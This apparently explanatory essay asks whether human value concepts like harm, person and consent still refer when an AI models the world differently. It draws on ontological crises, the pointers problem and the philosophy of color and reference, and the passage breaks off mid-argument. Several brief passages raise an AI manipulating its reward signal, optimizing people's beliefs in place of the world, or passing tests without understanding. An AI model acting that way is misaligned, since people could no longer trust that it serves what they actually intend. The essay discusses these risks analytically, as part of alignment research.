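# Whether human value concepts survive when an AI represents the world differently

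## What would it mean for an AI to lose a human concept?

People use concepts such as harm, person and consent to say what they care about. An AI system that predicts the world builds an internal description of it that may not contain those concepts, much as a physicist's account of light contains wavelengths but no colors. Whether human goals can survive this mismatch is a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It is also a version of an old question in philosophy, where color has long been the standard example. We can ask whether a concept still refers to anything when the best description of the world leaves it out, whether the AI could work out what it refers to, and whether the AI would care. These questions have separate answers, and much of the confusion in the subject comes from treating them as one.

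### Concepts, reference and world models

A concept is a way of sorting things that a mind can use in thought. Someone who can pick the dog out of a line-up of mammals has the concept dog. The extension of a concept is the set of all things it correctly applies to, so the extension of dog includes dogs that nobody has ever met. Reference is the relation between a word or concept and the thing or property in the world that it is about. The name "Rex" refers to one particular dog, even if the neighbors are wrong about the dog's breed. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a human and a robot looking at the same tree. Does each of them think of the tree as a thing at all? If they talk about it, are they talking about the same thing?

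A world model is the internal representation an agent uses to predict what will happen. A person uses one to find the light switch in a dark bedroom. A world model's ontology is the set of objects, properties and variables it uses. For example, a subway map's ontology includes stations and lines but not streets. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists, and *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) distinguishes the two senses.) A latent variable is a quantity in a world model that the agent infers rather than observes directly. When a parent sees a high number on a thermometer and infers an infection, the infection is a latent variable.

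Ngo (2022), in *Science-informed normativity*, uses explanations of fire and disease to illustrate how ontologies change. People once explained them by spirits and curses, later by phlogiston and miasmas, and now by oxidation and bacteria. Some older concepts, such as absolute space and time, are still used as approximations, while others are dropped.

### A goal in the wrong terms

A better ontology only helps an agent that just makes predictions. If the agent also has a goal, changing ontologies can cause a problem, because the goal was defined in terms of a particular ontology. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by how atoms move. If it adopts a quantum ontology, that ontology may contain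 no atoms, so the goal would refer to things the agent no longer represents. One option is to define the goal over the agent's sense inputs, which stay the same whatever the theory. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the builders care about the environment, and a reward signal is a proxy for it that the agent may learn to manipulate. The alternative is to translate the goal from the old model to the new one. De Blanc offered a method for doing this but called it ad hoc.

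The best-known example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an alignment reference site that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started. The task is to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The example uses diamond because its definition seems precise. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that have covalent bonds (shared electrons) with four other carbon atoms.

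Suppose the programmers know chemistry but not nuclear physics. The AI's model represents each atom as a basic token with a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The goal is defined by a rule that counts type-6 tokens bonded to exactly four other type-6 tokens. Within that ontology, the rule identifies diamond exactly. Experiments then reveal that atoms have parts, and the AI adopts a better model that contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 tokens. The rule now has nothing to count, although the diamonds in the world haven't changed.

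The common-sense answer is that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons, so the agent should swap in the new description and carry on. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and lists it as an open problem for which nobody had proposed even a candidate formula.

An agent that cannot take the step behaves strangely. If it can only consider universes made of classical atoms, the simplest one that fits the new experiments contains an enormous computer, itself made of atoms, which simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. So the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside that computer and places no value on the carbon in front of it. Arbital points out that an agent that cannot believe in a universe made of quarks acts exactly like one that believes in it and is indifferent to everything there.

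Successful rebinding also involves a choice. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than the common form of carbon but forms the same chemical bonds. The programmers had never heard of neutrons, and their rule does not settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the problem arises only because the toy example defines carbon by hand. In the commenter's view, a serious system would learn what "carbon" or "programmer" means from experience, and whatever process found the referent the first time could find it again under the new physics. This is a good reply for diamonds, and it fits present practice, since developers train AI systems on data. It helps less when experience leaves a concept's boundary open, as with carbon-14, or when the concept concerns something the learner never observes, and much of what people value is like that.

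### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) explains why, using a textbook decision-maker to stand in for a human. This agent has a world model made of variables linked by cause and effect, and a utility function u, which gives a number to each way things might be. It picks the action a that maximizes E[u(X) | a], the expected utility given that action. The difficulty lies in X, the things that utility depends on. People care mostly about things like trees, houses and other people, which they infer from the light that reaches their retinas, and they have few preferences about the light itself. So X consists mostly of latent variables in the person's own model.

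People also want those variables to actually have certain values, not just to believe that they do. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks the two worlds about equally, despite strongly preferring the one without the genocide. If some pictures do include news footage of mass graves, and the person ranks those low, the AI may learn only that people dislike the coverage, and so optimize what people believe about the world rather than the world itself. The truth also doesn't always come out eventually. Someone can hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, and never find out.

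If what matters is the true value of a latent variable, the variable must have a true value. But a latent variable is only part of somebody's model, so it may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. There are no ghosts, so there is no happiness for an AI to increase. An AI that adopts the person's world model has a well-defined goal but makes bad predictions. If it keeps its own model, it predicts well, but the inputs to the goal may be undefined in that model. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, the variables in a person's model correspond to, and what "correspond" means.

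Wentworth does not think every concept is like the ghost. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an observer who examines one tree learns something about others. Even an alien with a radically different world model could notice this pattern.

The ghost example confused some readers, who asked why it mattered, since ghosts that don't exist can't be unhappy. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) gives a fuller version, in which people explain honesty, diligence and the ban on murdering relatives by the wishes of ancestral ghosts. If they learned that the ghosts don't exist, they might keep the rules and drop the explanation. They might drop the rules too and keep what never depended on ghosts, such as dancing and physical pleasure. Or they might try to work out which rules they would have held anyway. They would not know which reaction to trust,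 and an AI trying to help them could not work out the answer from their old beliefs alone.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, are partly reassuring about how often to expect this kind of trouble. Everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs, so people can keep their values when their understanding of physics changes. Parents who learn about quarks, for example, rarely love their children less. But Demski and Garrabrant add in a footnote that they would also like to be able to say what happens when the high-level model changes. That case is more worrying for an AI, because its everyday categories may differ from human ones, as well as its physics. Arbital similarly argues that a machine would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new particles.

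### Losing a variable, losing information, losing a motive

"Losing a concept" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

An AI has lost a concept as a variable when its world model has no entry for the concept but keeps enough information to compute it. For example, a model that describes atoms by their protons needs no separate entry for carbon, because it can identify carbon as any atom with six protons. Demski's example is depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition but many psychologists think is a set of phenomena that strongly reinforce one another. An AI might model each of these phenomena and every link between them without having a variable for depression. It would lack a translation from its own variables to the human concept. That translation could be long, since one high-level state may have many physical forms. Pain, for instance, may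 be a different physical state in a human brain than in a chimpanzee brain, a possibility that Pärnpuu treats as a harder class of the problem than simple cases such as heat.

An AI has lost a concept as information when no translation could recover it from the model. This happens when two situations that differ in the concept look identical in the model, so nothing computed from the model can separate them. For example, a red apple and a green one may come out the same gray in a black-and-white photograph, and then studying the print can't reveal which was which. Wentworth mentions a smiling face that may really be a rictus grin. A model that keeps only the outward shape of faces has lost the difference, and the remedy, if there is one, is to collect more data.

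An AI without a variable for ghosts has lost no information, because there were never any ghosts. So when a human concept cannot be computed from an AI's model, either the model is missing something or the concept never referred to anything. The second explanation is easy to accept for ghosts, but for some of the concepts that people build their ethics on, the choice between the two is the main point in dispute.

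Lastly, an AI has lost a concept as a motive when it represents the concept accurately but its choices do not depend on it. A competent swindler, for example, follows closely what the victim has understood and agreed to, and uses that knowledge to steal. Better translation or more data would not fix this. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* shows why with an imaginary species that values warmth in the world for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some of its members might stop caring about warmth, while others might go on valuing it under the new description. Both groups know the same physics and neither is inconsistent, because whether to go on caring about heat is a normative question that physics does not settle. The article recommends continuing to care as the default, and openly presents this as a recommendation.

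For that reason, losing a motive does not affect reference. "Consent" refers to the same thing whether or not someone, such as a swindler, cares about it. A missing variable or missing information does affect reference, or at least whether the AI can find the referent, but neither proves that the referent is unreal.

Talking with an AI is a poor way to find out which loss, if any, has occurred. Current language models discuss consent fluently. But Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam written for people is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways that people do. Otherwise, the model may score well without understanding the concepts.

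### Harm, person, consent, and why color helps

Diamond was meant to be the easy case. The literature on how concepts attach to the world mostly uses examples like dogs, trees and volumes of gas, and *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes it for very rarely getting to friendship or loyalty. The value concepts at issue here are fuzzier, like friendship and loyalty. Someone is harmed when their life goes worse in a way that matters, for example through a broken leg or stolen savings. A person is a being with moral standing of its own, whom others can wrong. Consent is permission given freely and with understanding, and it separates surgery from assault.

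Changes in ontology already disturb such concepts in human thought. Ngo describes an egoist who comes to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. This egoist no longer has one future self to favor, and may begin to value the experiences of people who are "partially them". In another example, two people who refuse to coerce anyone start to see themselves as collections of subagents with different aims. One decides that bullying oneself with guilt is a form of coercion and the other does not, so they end up with very different views despite starting with nearly the same ones. Arbital treats chimpanzees as a case like carbon-14, because once minds turn out to have parts, somebody has to decide whether a being with some of the parts is a person.

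Color is a simpler case for studying these questions. Democritus held that there is "by convention color, in reality only atoms and the void", and physicists predict the behavior of light without any variable for red. Yet people mostly agree about which tomatoes are red. Scientists can measure the light and the human response separately, so they can say with some precision what an observer without color vision is missing. Nobody can yet do this for an observer without a sense of harm. Philosophers have also worked out the main positions in detail: colors are physical properties, dispositions to affect observers, or projections of the mind onto things. These positions differ on what happens to a concept that physics leaves out, and few people's moral commitments depend on which is right about color.

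## What are colors, and what does a machine that records only light leave out?

Sunlight is a mixture of wavelengths, and a surface reflects some of them more than others. A surface's reflectance is the fraction of incoming light that it reflects at each wavelength. A ripe tomato reflects much of the long-wavelength light and little of the rest. The light leaving the tomato depends partly on the lighting, but reflectance is a property of the tomato itself and stays nearly the same under any lighting. Human vision tracks reflectance fairly well. Byrne and Hilbert (2003) point out in *Color realism and color science* that a tomato doesn't seem to change color when someone carries it from a sunny vegetable patch into a kitchen lit by an ordinary bulb.

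The eye discards most of the detail in light. Color vision relies on cones, receptor cells in the retina that work in good light. People normally have three types, which respond best to short, middle and long wavelengths. Each type responds to a broad range of wavelengths, but its output is a single number that shows how strongly it was stimulated, not which wavelengths stimulated it. The eye therefore reduces a continuous spectrum to three numbers, and many physically different spectra must produce the same three numbers, as *Color constancy in real-world settings* explains. Lights or surfaces that differ physically but look the same color to an observer are called metamers.

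### Two machines and three surfaces

An invented example shows exactly what an observer can lose. Suppose that light comes in only four bands, so that four numbers (b1, b2, b3, b4) give a surface's reflectance, and that the lamp is equally bright in all four. People have three sensors, and two of them overlap, as real cones do:

S = b1, M = b2 + b3, L = b3 + b4

Two machines measure the same surfaces that the people see. The four-band machine records all four numbers separately, while the two-sum machine records only b1 + b2 and b3 + b4.

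| Surface | Four-band machine (b1, b2, b3, b4) | People (S, M, L) | Two-sum machine (b1 + b2, b3 + b4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.9) |
| B | (0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.9) |
| D | (0.3, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.8, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.9) |

A and B are metamers for people. B reflects 0.2 more than A in b2 and b4 and 0.2 less in b3, and these differences cancel out in both M and L. Differences of 0.1 or 0.3 would also cancel out, so a whole range of surfaces matches A. The range runs from (0.2, 0, 0.9, 0) to (0.2, 0.9, 0, 0.9). People see these two surfaces as the same color even though they have little in common physically.

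The four-band machine records A and B as different surfaces and has no entry for the color they share. But given the weights that human sensors apply to the bands, it can compute the human reading exactly by adding b2 to b3 and b3 to b4. Color is missing only as a separate variable, much as a model made of protons has no entry for carbon. These weights are facts about human eyes, so the machine can't find them by measuring surfaces. Someone has to supply them, or the machine has to study people.

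The two-sum machine doesn't record enough information to determine color. It gets (0.5, 0.9) from both A and D, which people can tell apart, and even perfect knowledge of human eyes wouldn't let it distinguish them. Yet it can distinguish A from B, which people can't, so it isn't just a less detailed version of human sight. Anyone who tested it only on pairs like A and B would conclude it saw colors better than people.

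A different lamp can restore lost information. If the new lamp is twice as bright in b2 and b3, people read A as (0.2, 1.8, 1.5) and B as (0.2, 1.8, 1.3), so the two no longer match. *Rethinking Colour Constancy* describes real metamers that stop matching in the same way when the light changes. The new lamp also lets the two-sum machine tell A from D, since it now reads (0.8, 1.5) for A and (0.7, 1.5) for D. If the machine knows how the lamp has changed, it can subtract its old readings from the new ones to get b2 and b3 separately, then work out b1 and b4. So whether an observer has lost information permanently depends partly on whether it can change the scene and look again.

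Metamers are uncommon among real surfaces. Simulations in *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* compared about 203 million pairs of surfaces under measured real-world lighting. Only about 6 pairs in 100,000 were indistinguishable to people with three cone types, though such pairs were 14 to 21 times as common for people with two. In a natural scene, an observer that sorted surfaces by reflectance would therefore rarely disagree about which surfaces match with one that sorted them by how they look to people, and the two observers would be easy to confuse. Byrne and Hilbert note, however, that modern color technology produces many near matches between physically different things.

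### Do tomatoes have the property they look to have?

Once the four-band machine has the weights, it can predict which surfaces people will see as matching. But it may not have captured color, because the three numbers describe how strongly a surface stimulates an eye, and people don't seem to be talking about their eyes when they call a tomato red.

Byrne and Hilbert pose the problem of color realism as two questions. To someone with normal vision in good light, a tomato appears to have a distinctive property. Strawberries and cherries appear to have it too, and English speakers call it "red". What is this property, and do tomatoes really have it?

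Tomatoes might not be red, even though they look red. Things can appear to have properties they lack, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where lines of equal length look unequal. If tomatoes aren't red, color vision is an illusion on a very large scale. Byrne and Hilbert call this view odd but not incoherent, and they suspect that most color scientists believe something like it. The psychologist Stephen Palmer, for example, wrote in a vision textbook that color is a property of our visual experiences and not of the objects we look at.

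Byrne and Hilbert blame bad arguments for part of the tendency to put color in the mind. An experience of a tomato is an event in someone's nervous system. It represents the color red, but it isn't itself red, any more than the word "red" is. Seeing red requires eyes and a brain, but that doesn't mean the color depends on them. Similarly, a household thermostat detects that a room is below 65°F only if someone has set the dial correctly, but the room's temperature doesn't depend on the thermostat. These replies remove two reasons for putting color in the mind, but there may be better ones.

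Byrne and Hilbert also say that the problem is about a property, not a word or concept. They compare it to the biology of digestion. Biologists want to know what the human body can digest, and they don't care that ordinary speakers refuse to call vitamin tablets food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997, revised 2024) objects that we need the word "red" to say which property we are asking about, so we can't ignore how people use it. This objection has more force for harm and consent than for food. Biologists can study digestion without first settling what people mean by "food", but it is hard to see how someone could study harm without first asking what people mean by "harm".

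### The rival answers

Physicalism holds that colors are physical properties. In Byrne and Hilbert's version, a color is a type of reflectance, so A and B share a color because their different reflectances belong to one type. They would still share it if there had never been any people. Primitivism also places colors in the objects but denies that they are reflectances or anything else that physics describes. A color is a simple quality of its own kind, which we can't analyze into anything else. Both views are forms of realism, which says that a quality belongs to things independently of how observers respond to them. (Some primitivists are not realists, because they think colors would have to be simple qualities of this kind and that nothing has them.)

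Dispositionalism holds that a color is a thing's tendency to produce a certain visual experience in certain observers under certain conditions. Byrne and Hilbert, who argue against dispositionalism in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, say that on this view green is the disposition to cause experiences of kind K in perceivers of kind P in conditions of kind C. The conditions matter because a green car may look gray in an underground garage. For a dispositionalist, two things share a color because they look alike to normal people in normal light.

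Dispositionalism is one form of relationalism, the view that colors are relations between things, observers and conditions. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen defends a version in which a thing can be red only for a given perceiver in given circumstances. On this view, A and B are the same color for people and different colors for a creature with four-band eyes, and neither the people nor the creature are mistaken.

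Projectivism is the view that the mind attributes to things a quality that comes from its own experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to toothache, where the pain seems to be in the tooth. Eliminativism is the view that objects such as tomatoes have no colors. Many projectivists are also eliminativists, because they think tomatoes lack the color that people project onto them. But an eliminativist can also hold that nothing is colored, not even experiences, just as someone who doesn't believe in witches thinks there are none anywhere. Some eliminativists, called color fictionalists, would keep everyday talk about colors because it is useful, but treat it as make-believe.

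Supporters of all these views can accept every number in the table above. They disagree about what "red" refers to, if anything, and more measurements of A, B and D would not settle that. So an AI could predict every color judgment people make without establishing whether those judgments are true.

### What can we stop believing about a color?

Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, asks what a property would have to be like to deserve the name of a color. Some beliefs about colors are peripheral, so people could give them up and still be talking about the same thing. Others are core. If a core belief turned out to be false, we would have trouble saying what it was false of, and would be "deprived of a subject matter". The belief that atoms have no parts turned out to be peripheral to the concept of carbon, while the belief that spirits survive death is core to the concept of a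 ghost.

Johnston lists five beliefs with a claim to be core, using the color canary yellow:

- Paradigms: some of the things we treat as standard examples of canary yellow, such as certain canaries, really are canary yellow.
- Explanation: a thing's being canary yellow sometimes causes us to see it as canary yellow.
- Unity: because of what the shades are, canary yellow has its own fixed place among them. For instance, it isn't a shade of blue.
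- Perceptual availability: we can be justified in believing that something is canary yellow just by looking at it.
- Revelation: an ordinary experience of seeing canary yellow shows us its whole nature. We may later learn which things have the color, but there is nothing more to learn about the color itself.

According to Johnston, the science of vision shows that Explanation and Revelation can't both be true. Three kinds of things outside us cause experiences of canary yellow: the microscopic structure of surfaces, their tendency to reflect certain light, and their tendency to look canary yellow to people. If Explanation is true, the color must be one of these. But seeing a canary reveals almost nothing about the nature of surface structure or reflectance, so neither fits Revelation.

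The tendency to look canary yellow is a harder case, because an experience can reveal a tendency. Johnston once ate an apricot on a rough ferry crossing and felt sick. He thought that by feeling sick and recognizing the apricot's power at work, he knew the full nature of its power to nauseate him on rough seas. But Revelation also requires colors to be as they look, and most colors don't look like relations between a thing and a viewer. The swirling colors on the back of a compact disc do, since they shift as the viewer moves. A canary's yellow stays the same when the viewer moves or the light changes, and it looks like a feature of the bird alone. So none of the causes has the nature that the experience seems to reveal.

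Anyone who insists on all five beliefs must therefore say that nothing has a steady color. Johnston calls this speaking "ever so inclusively". We can instead speak "more or less inclusively" and say that the world is colored, because some properties fit enough of the beliefs to deserve the names of colors. Johnston would give up Revelation but keep Explanation, arguing that a color that never caused anyone to see it would be invisible. Johnston thinks eliminativists typically go wrong by treating the most demanding conception of color as the only serious one.

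Johnston thinks that dispositions to look colored are the best candidates for colors, since they satisfy the other four beliefs, while physical properties must fail either Unity or availability. But a tomato has both the disposition and the physical properties, and nothing about the tomato settles which of them to call "red", so somebody has to choose, as with carbon-14 diamonds. Johnston says that the choice depends on human interests. He argues that people value being acquainted with the nature of what they see, and that dispositions let them do this.

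### Whose beliefs are core?

The list rests on Johnston's own view of what people believe. Roberts and Schmidtke (2019), in *Folk Core Beliefs about Color*, tested it with two surveys, each of 300 people without philosophical training. The first used volunteers from a British university, mostly students, and the second used online workers in the United States. Participants rated simplified versions of the five beliefs on a ten-point scale, and the second survey added the negation of each statement to catch people who agree with everything. Agreement was highest for Paradigms, at 94% in the first survey and 100% in the second. It was 87% and 90% for Unity, 82% and 91% for Availability, and 78% and 79% for Revelation. Explanation, which Johnston wants to keep, had the lowest agreement, at 66% and 59%, although the difference from Revelation was statistically significant only in the second survey.

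These results are a problem for Johnston's argument, but they don't refute it. As Roberts and Schmidtke acknowledge, a belief can be popular without being core. Nearly everyone agrees that some bananas are yellow, but if all bananas turned blue tomorrow, people would still know what yellow is. Johnston's reason for keeping Explanation doesn't depend on its popularity either. The figures do imply that at least 38% of the second group agreed with both Revelation and Explanation. If Johnston is right that the two conflict, many people use the concept of color every day while holding beliefs about it that can't all be true.

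According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Revelation is an everyday belief, and it looks more like a philosopher's idea. The surveys count somewhat against this, though a student who agrees that seeing a red dress can give a complete understanding of red may not have the philosophical doctrine in mind. *The Myth of the Common-Sense Conception of Colour* (Adams and Hansen 2020) goes further, arguing that beliefs about color have varied so much over history that there is no single common-sense conception for philosophers to analyze. It also discusses experiments in which participants split about evenly between treating colors as relational and treating them as intrinsic to objects. The encyclopedia entry suggests that the paper's conclusion may be premature. If the conclusion is right, Johnston's test still works, but we must specify whose beliefs we are testing,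 and different people may get different answers about whether their concept refers.

Johnston says the same remarks apply to many concepts, if not all. So there may be no plain yes or no answer to whether a human concept still refers to anything once an AI has a better model of the world. The answer depends on which beliefs about, say, harm or consent have to stay true, and the AI's model can't settle that by itself.

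Johnston gives an example about persons in a footnote. Each of us seems to ourselves to be a simple subject of experience, which tempts us to think that a person could survive any amount of physical and psychological change, however sudden. Johnston regards this as the same mistake as Revelation, because it assumes that we are simple things from the simple way we appear to ourselves. Suppose an AI's model contains bodies, brains and connections between mental states, but no simple subjects. The model contains no persons if the belief in simple subjects is core. If that belief is peripheral, the model may contain billions of persons, and people were wrong about what persons are like.

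## If colors are physical properties, are harm and consent like them?

Someone who gives up Revelation, the belief that seeing a color shows us its whole nature, can say that science discovered what colors are, as it did with water. If harm and consent are similar, they are real features of the world, and an AI could not abolish them by changing its categories, just as chemists did not abolish water by learning that it contains hydrogen. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants human values to survive. But this argument depends on whether colors are physical properties and whether moral words refer to things in the world the way "water" does.

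### Real, but of no interest to physics

Reflectance physicalism, which Hilbert defended in 1987 and later developed with Byrne, treats each color as a type of reflectance, and each type as a set of reflectances. Purple is a large set, since a plum and a purple shirt reflect light differently. Even an exact shade of purple is a set, though a smaller one, because surfaces with different reflectances can look identical in a given light (metamers).

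Byrne and Hilbert accept that a physicist would see no point in grouping reflectances this way, but they argue that the sets are still real. Physicists also have no use for the category of things that fit in a human hand, yet a pebble on a lifeless planet is either small enough to fit in one or not. Any surface belongs to infinitely many sets at once. Goldfish eyes respond to different sets from ours, so goldfish and people can see the same surface as having different colors and both be right.

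A harder problem for physicalism is how colors resemble one another. Purple is more like blue than like green, and orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, but graphs of reflectance show none of this. Byrne and Hilbert answer that vision represents surfaces as having proportions of four magnitudes: red, green, yellow and blue. Purple resembles blue because things of both colors look as if they have some blue in them. Their simplified version defines the magnitudes using L, M and S, which are how strongly light reflected from a surface would stimulate the long-, middle- and short-wavelength cones under a lamp that is equally bright at all wavelengths. A surface has some red if L is greater than M, and some green if M is greater than L. It has some yellow if L + M is greater than S, and some blue if L + M is less than S. By this rule, surfaces A and B in the four-band example are pure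 yellow, since L and M are both 0.9 and S is only 0.2. A lemon could meet this definition of yellow in a world without eyes, but only creatures with our cones would have thought to define yellow this way.

Primitivists, the other realists, think no formula about cones captures redness. Most of them accept that physically identical tomatoes must have the same color, although they have to explain why. In *Open your eyes*, Roberts (2014) defends primitivism against the objection that scientists can explain color experience without mentioning colors. We can also explain why people see tables without mentioning anything larger than particles, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables. The philosopher G. E. Moore held a similar view of goodness in 1903, comparing it to yellow as a simple quality that nobody can define. If Moore was right, an AI could know all of physics and still be unable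 to define goodness in physical terms.

Neither kind of realism is the consensus. Watkins and Shech (2025), in *The Metaphysics of Color*, defend objective colors but say their view is a minority opinion. Lyu (2024), in *Debunking Color Objectivism*, argues that realism conflicts with electrodynamics, because how a surface reflects light depends partly on its surroundings. A physicalist might reply that colors are physical properties of a surface together with its surroundings, and so still don't depend on observers. The more common objection to realism is that observers disagree about what color things are.

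### Which chip is pure green?

Pure green is green with no hint of blue or yellow. Byrne and Hilbert describe a 1968 study of 50 people with normal color vision, in which the wavelength that looked pure green varied from person to person between 490 and 520 nanometers. This range is wide because light 15 nanometers to either side of a person's pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to them. Some of the variation comes from pigments in the lens and retina, and some from inherited differences in the cones. In the four-band example, someone whose L sensor was a tenth less sensitive to b4 would see A as slightly greenish rather than pure yellow.

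The philosopher C. L. Hardin made this into an argument against realism. Suppose you and a colleague look at paint chips ranging from blue-green to green, and each of you picks the one that looks pure green to you. You pick different chips, although you both pass the standard tests of color vision and the light is good. Hardin thought only a convention could settle which chip is pure green. We could decree that it is the chip most people pick, but we could also adopt a different convention.

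In *Unknowable Color Facts*, Cutter sets out the options for a chip that looks pure green to Norma and yellowish green to Norm. They can't both be right if nothing can be pure green and yellowish green all over at once. Relationalists avoid the conflict by saying the chip has one color for Norma and another for Norm. If both are wrong, it's hard to see how the chip could have any exact color. So a realist will probably say one is right and the other wrong. Hardin and Cohen object that any choice between them would be arbitrary.

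People disagree about harm in a similar way. Nearly everyone agrees that breaking someone's leg harms them, but some people doubt that a betrayal harms a victim who never finds out about it. We have no agreed test for who perceives harm correctly.

### A fact that nobody can know

Byrne and Hilbert reply that Hardin has confused two questions. Convention settles how we should use the words "pure green", but whether a chip is the way it looks to you depends only on the chip. So you or your colleague may be right even if nobody can ever find out which. The philosopher Michael Tye says "God knows" about a similar case, in a passage Cutter quotes.

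This reply implies that most people are usually wrong about exact shades. Byrne and Hilbert think that's acceptable, because people still generally see green things as green, and because similar errors are common with shape. In aniseikonia, a person's two eyes form images of different sizes, so they misjudge whether a surface is facing them squarely, but nobody concludes that surfaces have no orientation. Similarly, our failure to identify a pure green chip doesn't show that there aren't any, because we can know that some chips are pure green without knowing which ones.

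The comparison with shape is limited because, as Byrne and Hilbert admit, we have no independent test for color. A carpenter can check the angle of a surface with a square, but the best evidence that a chip has a certain color is that most people with normal vision see it that way.

People also disagree about broader color categories. Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin, in *True Colors*, cite a study in which people sorted 34 samples into eight color categories. For seven of the samples, at least one person chose blue and at least one chose another category. Only two of those seven reached 80% agreement. Some of these people were choosing between blue and the neighboring category blue-green, so the result doesn't mean that people often confuse blue with a very different color. But Cohen and colleagues argue that vague words can't explain the disagreement, since it also appears in experiments that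 involve no naming.

A realist could concede that there are no pure hues, and *Tye's Missing Shade of Blue* (2007) recommends this as the most reasonable conclusion. Byrne and Hilbert think it would be hard to limit the conclusion to pure hues, because if nothing is pure green, it is unclear why anything would have any other shade.

I find the appeal to unknowable facts more successful against one complaint than another.

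Cutter successfully answers the complaint that color facts must be knowable by showing that rival views have unknowable color facts too. For example, if colors are dispositions to cause experiences, then whether a flower has a color for an ant depends on whether ants have experiences, and we have no feasible way to find out. The complaint about arbitrariness is harder to answer. Many slightly different sets of reflectances could be pure green, and nothing in physics singles one out, so something else must make "pure green" refer to one particular set. Cutter grants that a complete theory of how minds represent the world could identify that set. But Cohen predicts that anyone who doubts that either Norma or Norm is uniquely right would reject a theory that favored one of them.

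### How a word can outlive a theory

The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word can refer to something even if nothing fits the description speakers associate with it. They were arguing against one traditional view, on which a word refers to whatever fits that description. On that view, if a better theory showed that nothing fits the description, the word would refer to nothing.

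Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, imagines discovering that gold is really blue and only looked yellow because of an optical illusion common around gold mines. Newspapers would announce that gold is blue, not that gold doesn't exist. Iron pyrites, by contrast, looks like gold but isn't. We use the word "gold" for a kind of thing that people have found samples of, and we can be wrong about what that kind is like.

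Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew what the liquid was made of, so a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings about "water", even though one was talking about H2O and the other about XYZ. Putnam concludes that what is in a speaker's head doesn't settle what a word refers to. Speakers used "water" to mean the same liquid as the samples they pointed to, and scientists later discovered what makes something the same liquid.

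This is encouraging for the diamond example. "Carbon" referred to atoms with six protons before anyone had heard of protons, so the programmers' word referred to those atoms all along, even though the programmers couldn't identify the atoms with their counting rule.

Kripke makes similar points about heat. People first identified heat by how it feels, and it turned out to be the motion of molecules. There would still be heat if nobody could feel it. Kripke adds that if someone could detect heat only with an instrument, we might say they had a different concept with the same referent. A physicalist could say the same about a machine that works out colors from reflectance and a list of human cone sensitivities.

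In a footnote, Kripke extends the account to color, saying that "yellowness" refers to the external physical property we sense through the visual impression of yellow. The impression helps us pick out the property but isn't part of it, so lemons would still be yellow if human eyes changed. But this assumes there is one such property. Yellow things may have little in common beyond their effect on our eyes, unlike samples of water, which share a structure that explains how they behave. Kripke allows that if our samples of gold had turned out not to be a single kind, we might have said there were two kinds of gold, or stopped using the word. Gray argues that even "heat" and "light" challenge Kripke's account rather than support it.

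### From water to harm

Moral realists used this account to answer Moore. Moore argued that goodness can't be a natural property such as pleasantness, because we can always sensibly ask whether something with that property is good. But water is H2O, even though people in 1750 could have sensibly asked whether it was.

The philosopher Richard Boyd developed this into a theory of moral language. Taylor's *Can Robert Adams Survive Moral Twin Earth?* (2016) summarizes the theory as saying that moral terms refer to the properties that predominantly cause people to use them as they do. *Moral Twin Earth*, a 2011 blog post, gives the example that if people's praise and blame in fact depend on whether acts maximize happiness, then "right" refers to maximizing happiness.

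On this view, "harm" refers to whatever property regulates how people complain of injuries, treat them and demand compensation for them. People can be wrong about harm for a long time. Leaded gasoline, for example, was harming children even when many people thought it was harmless. Consent can have counterfeits, as gold does. If a surgeon lies to a patient about an operation, the patient's signature looks like consent but isn't.

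"Person" is a harder case. Our standard examples are adult humans, who can suffer, remember, plan and talk. Newborns and chimpanzees have only some of these abilities, and our use of the word may not depend on any one of them. "Person" might then be like "gold" in Kripke's story about mixed samples, and we would have to decide whether to divide the category or drop it.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's story into an objection to Boyd. Here is the argument, using an example from Daniel Muñoz:

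1. Suppose that Boyd is right, and that pleasure regulates how people on Earth use the word "good".
2. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "good" to praise things and decide what to do, but beauty regulates their use of it.
3. According to Boyd's theory, "good" refers to pleasure on Earth and to beauty on Moral Twin Earth.
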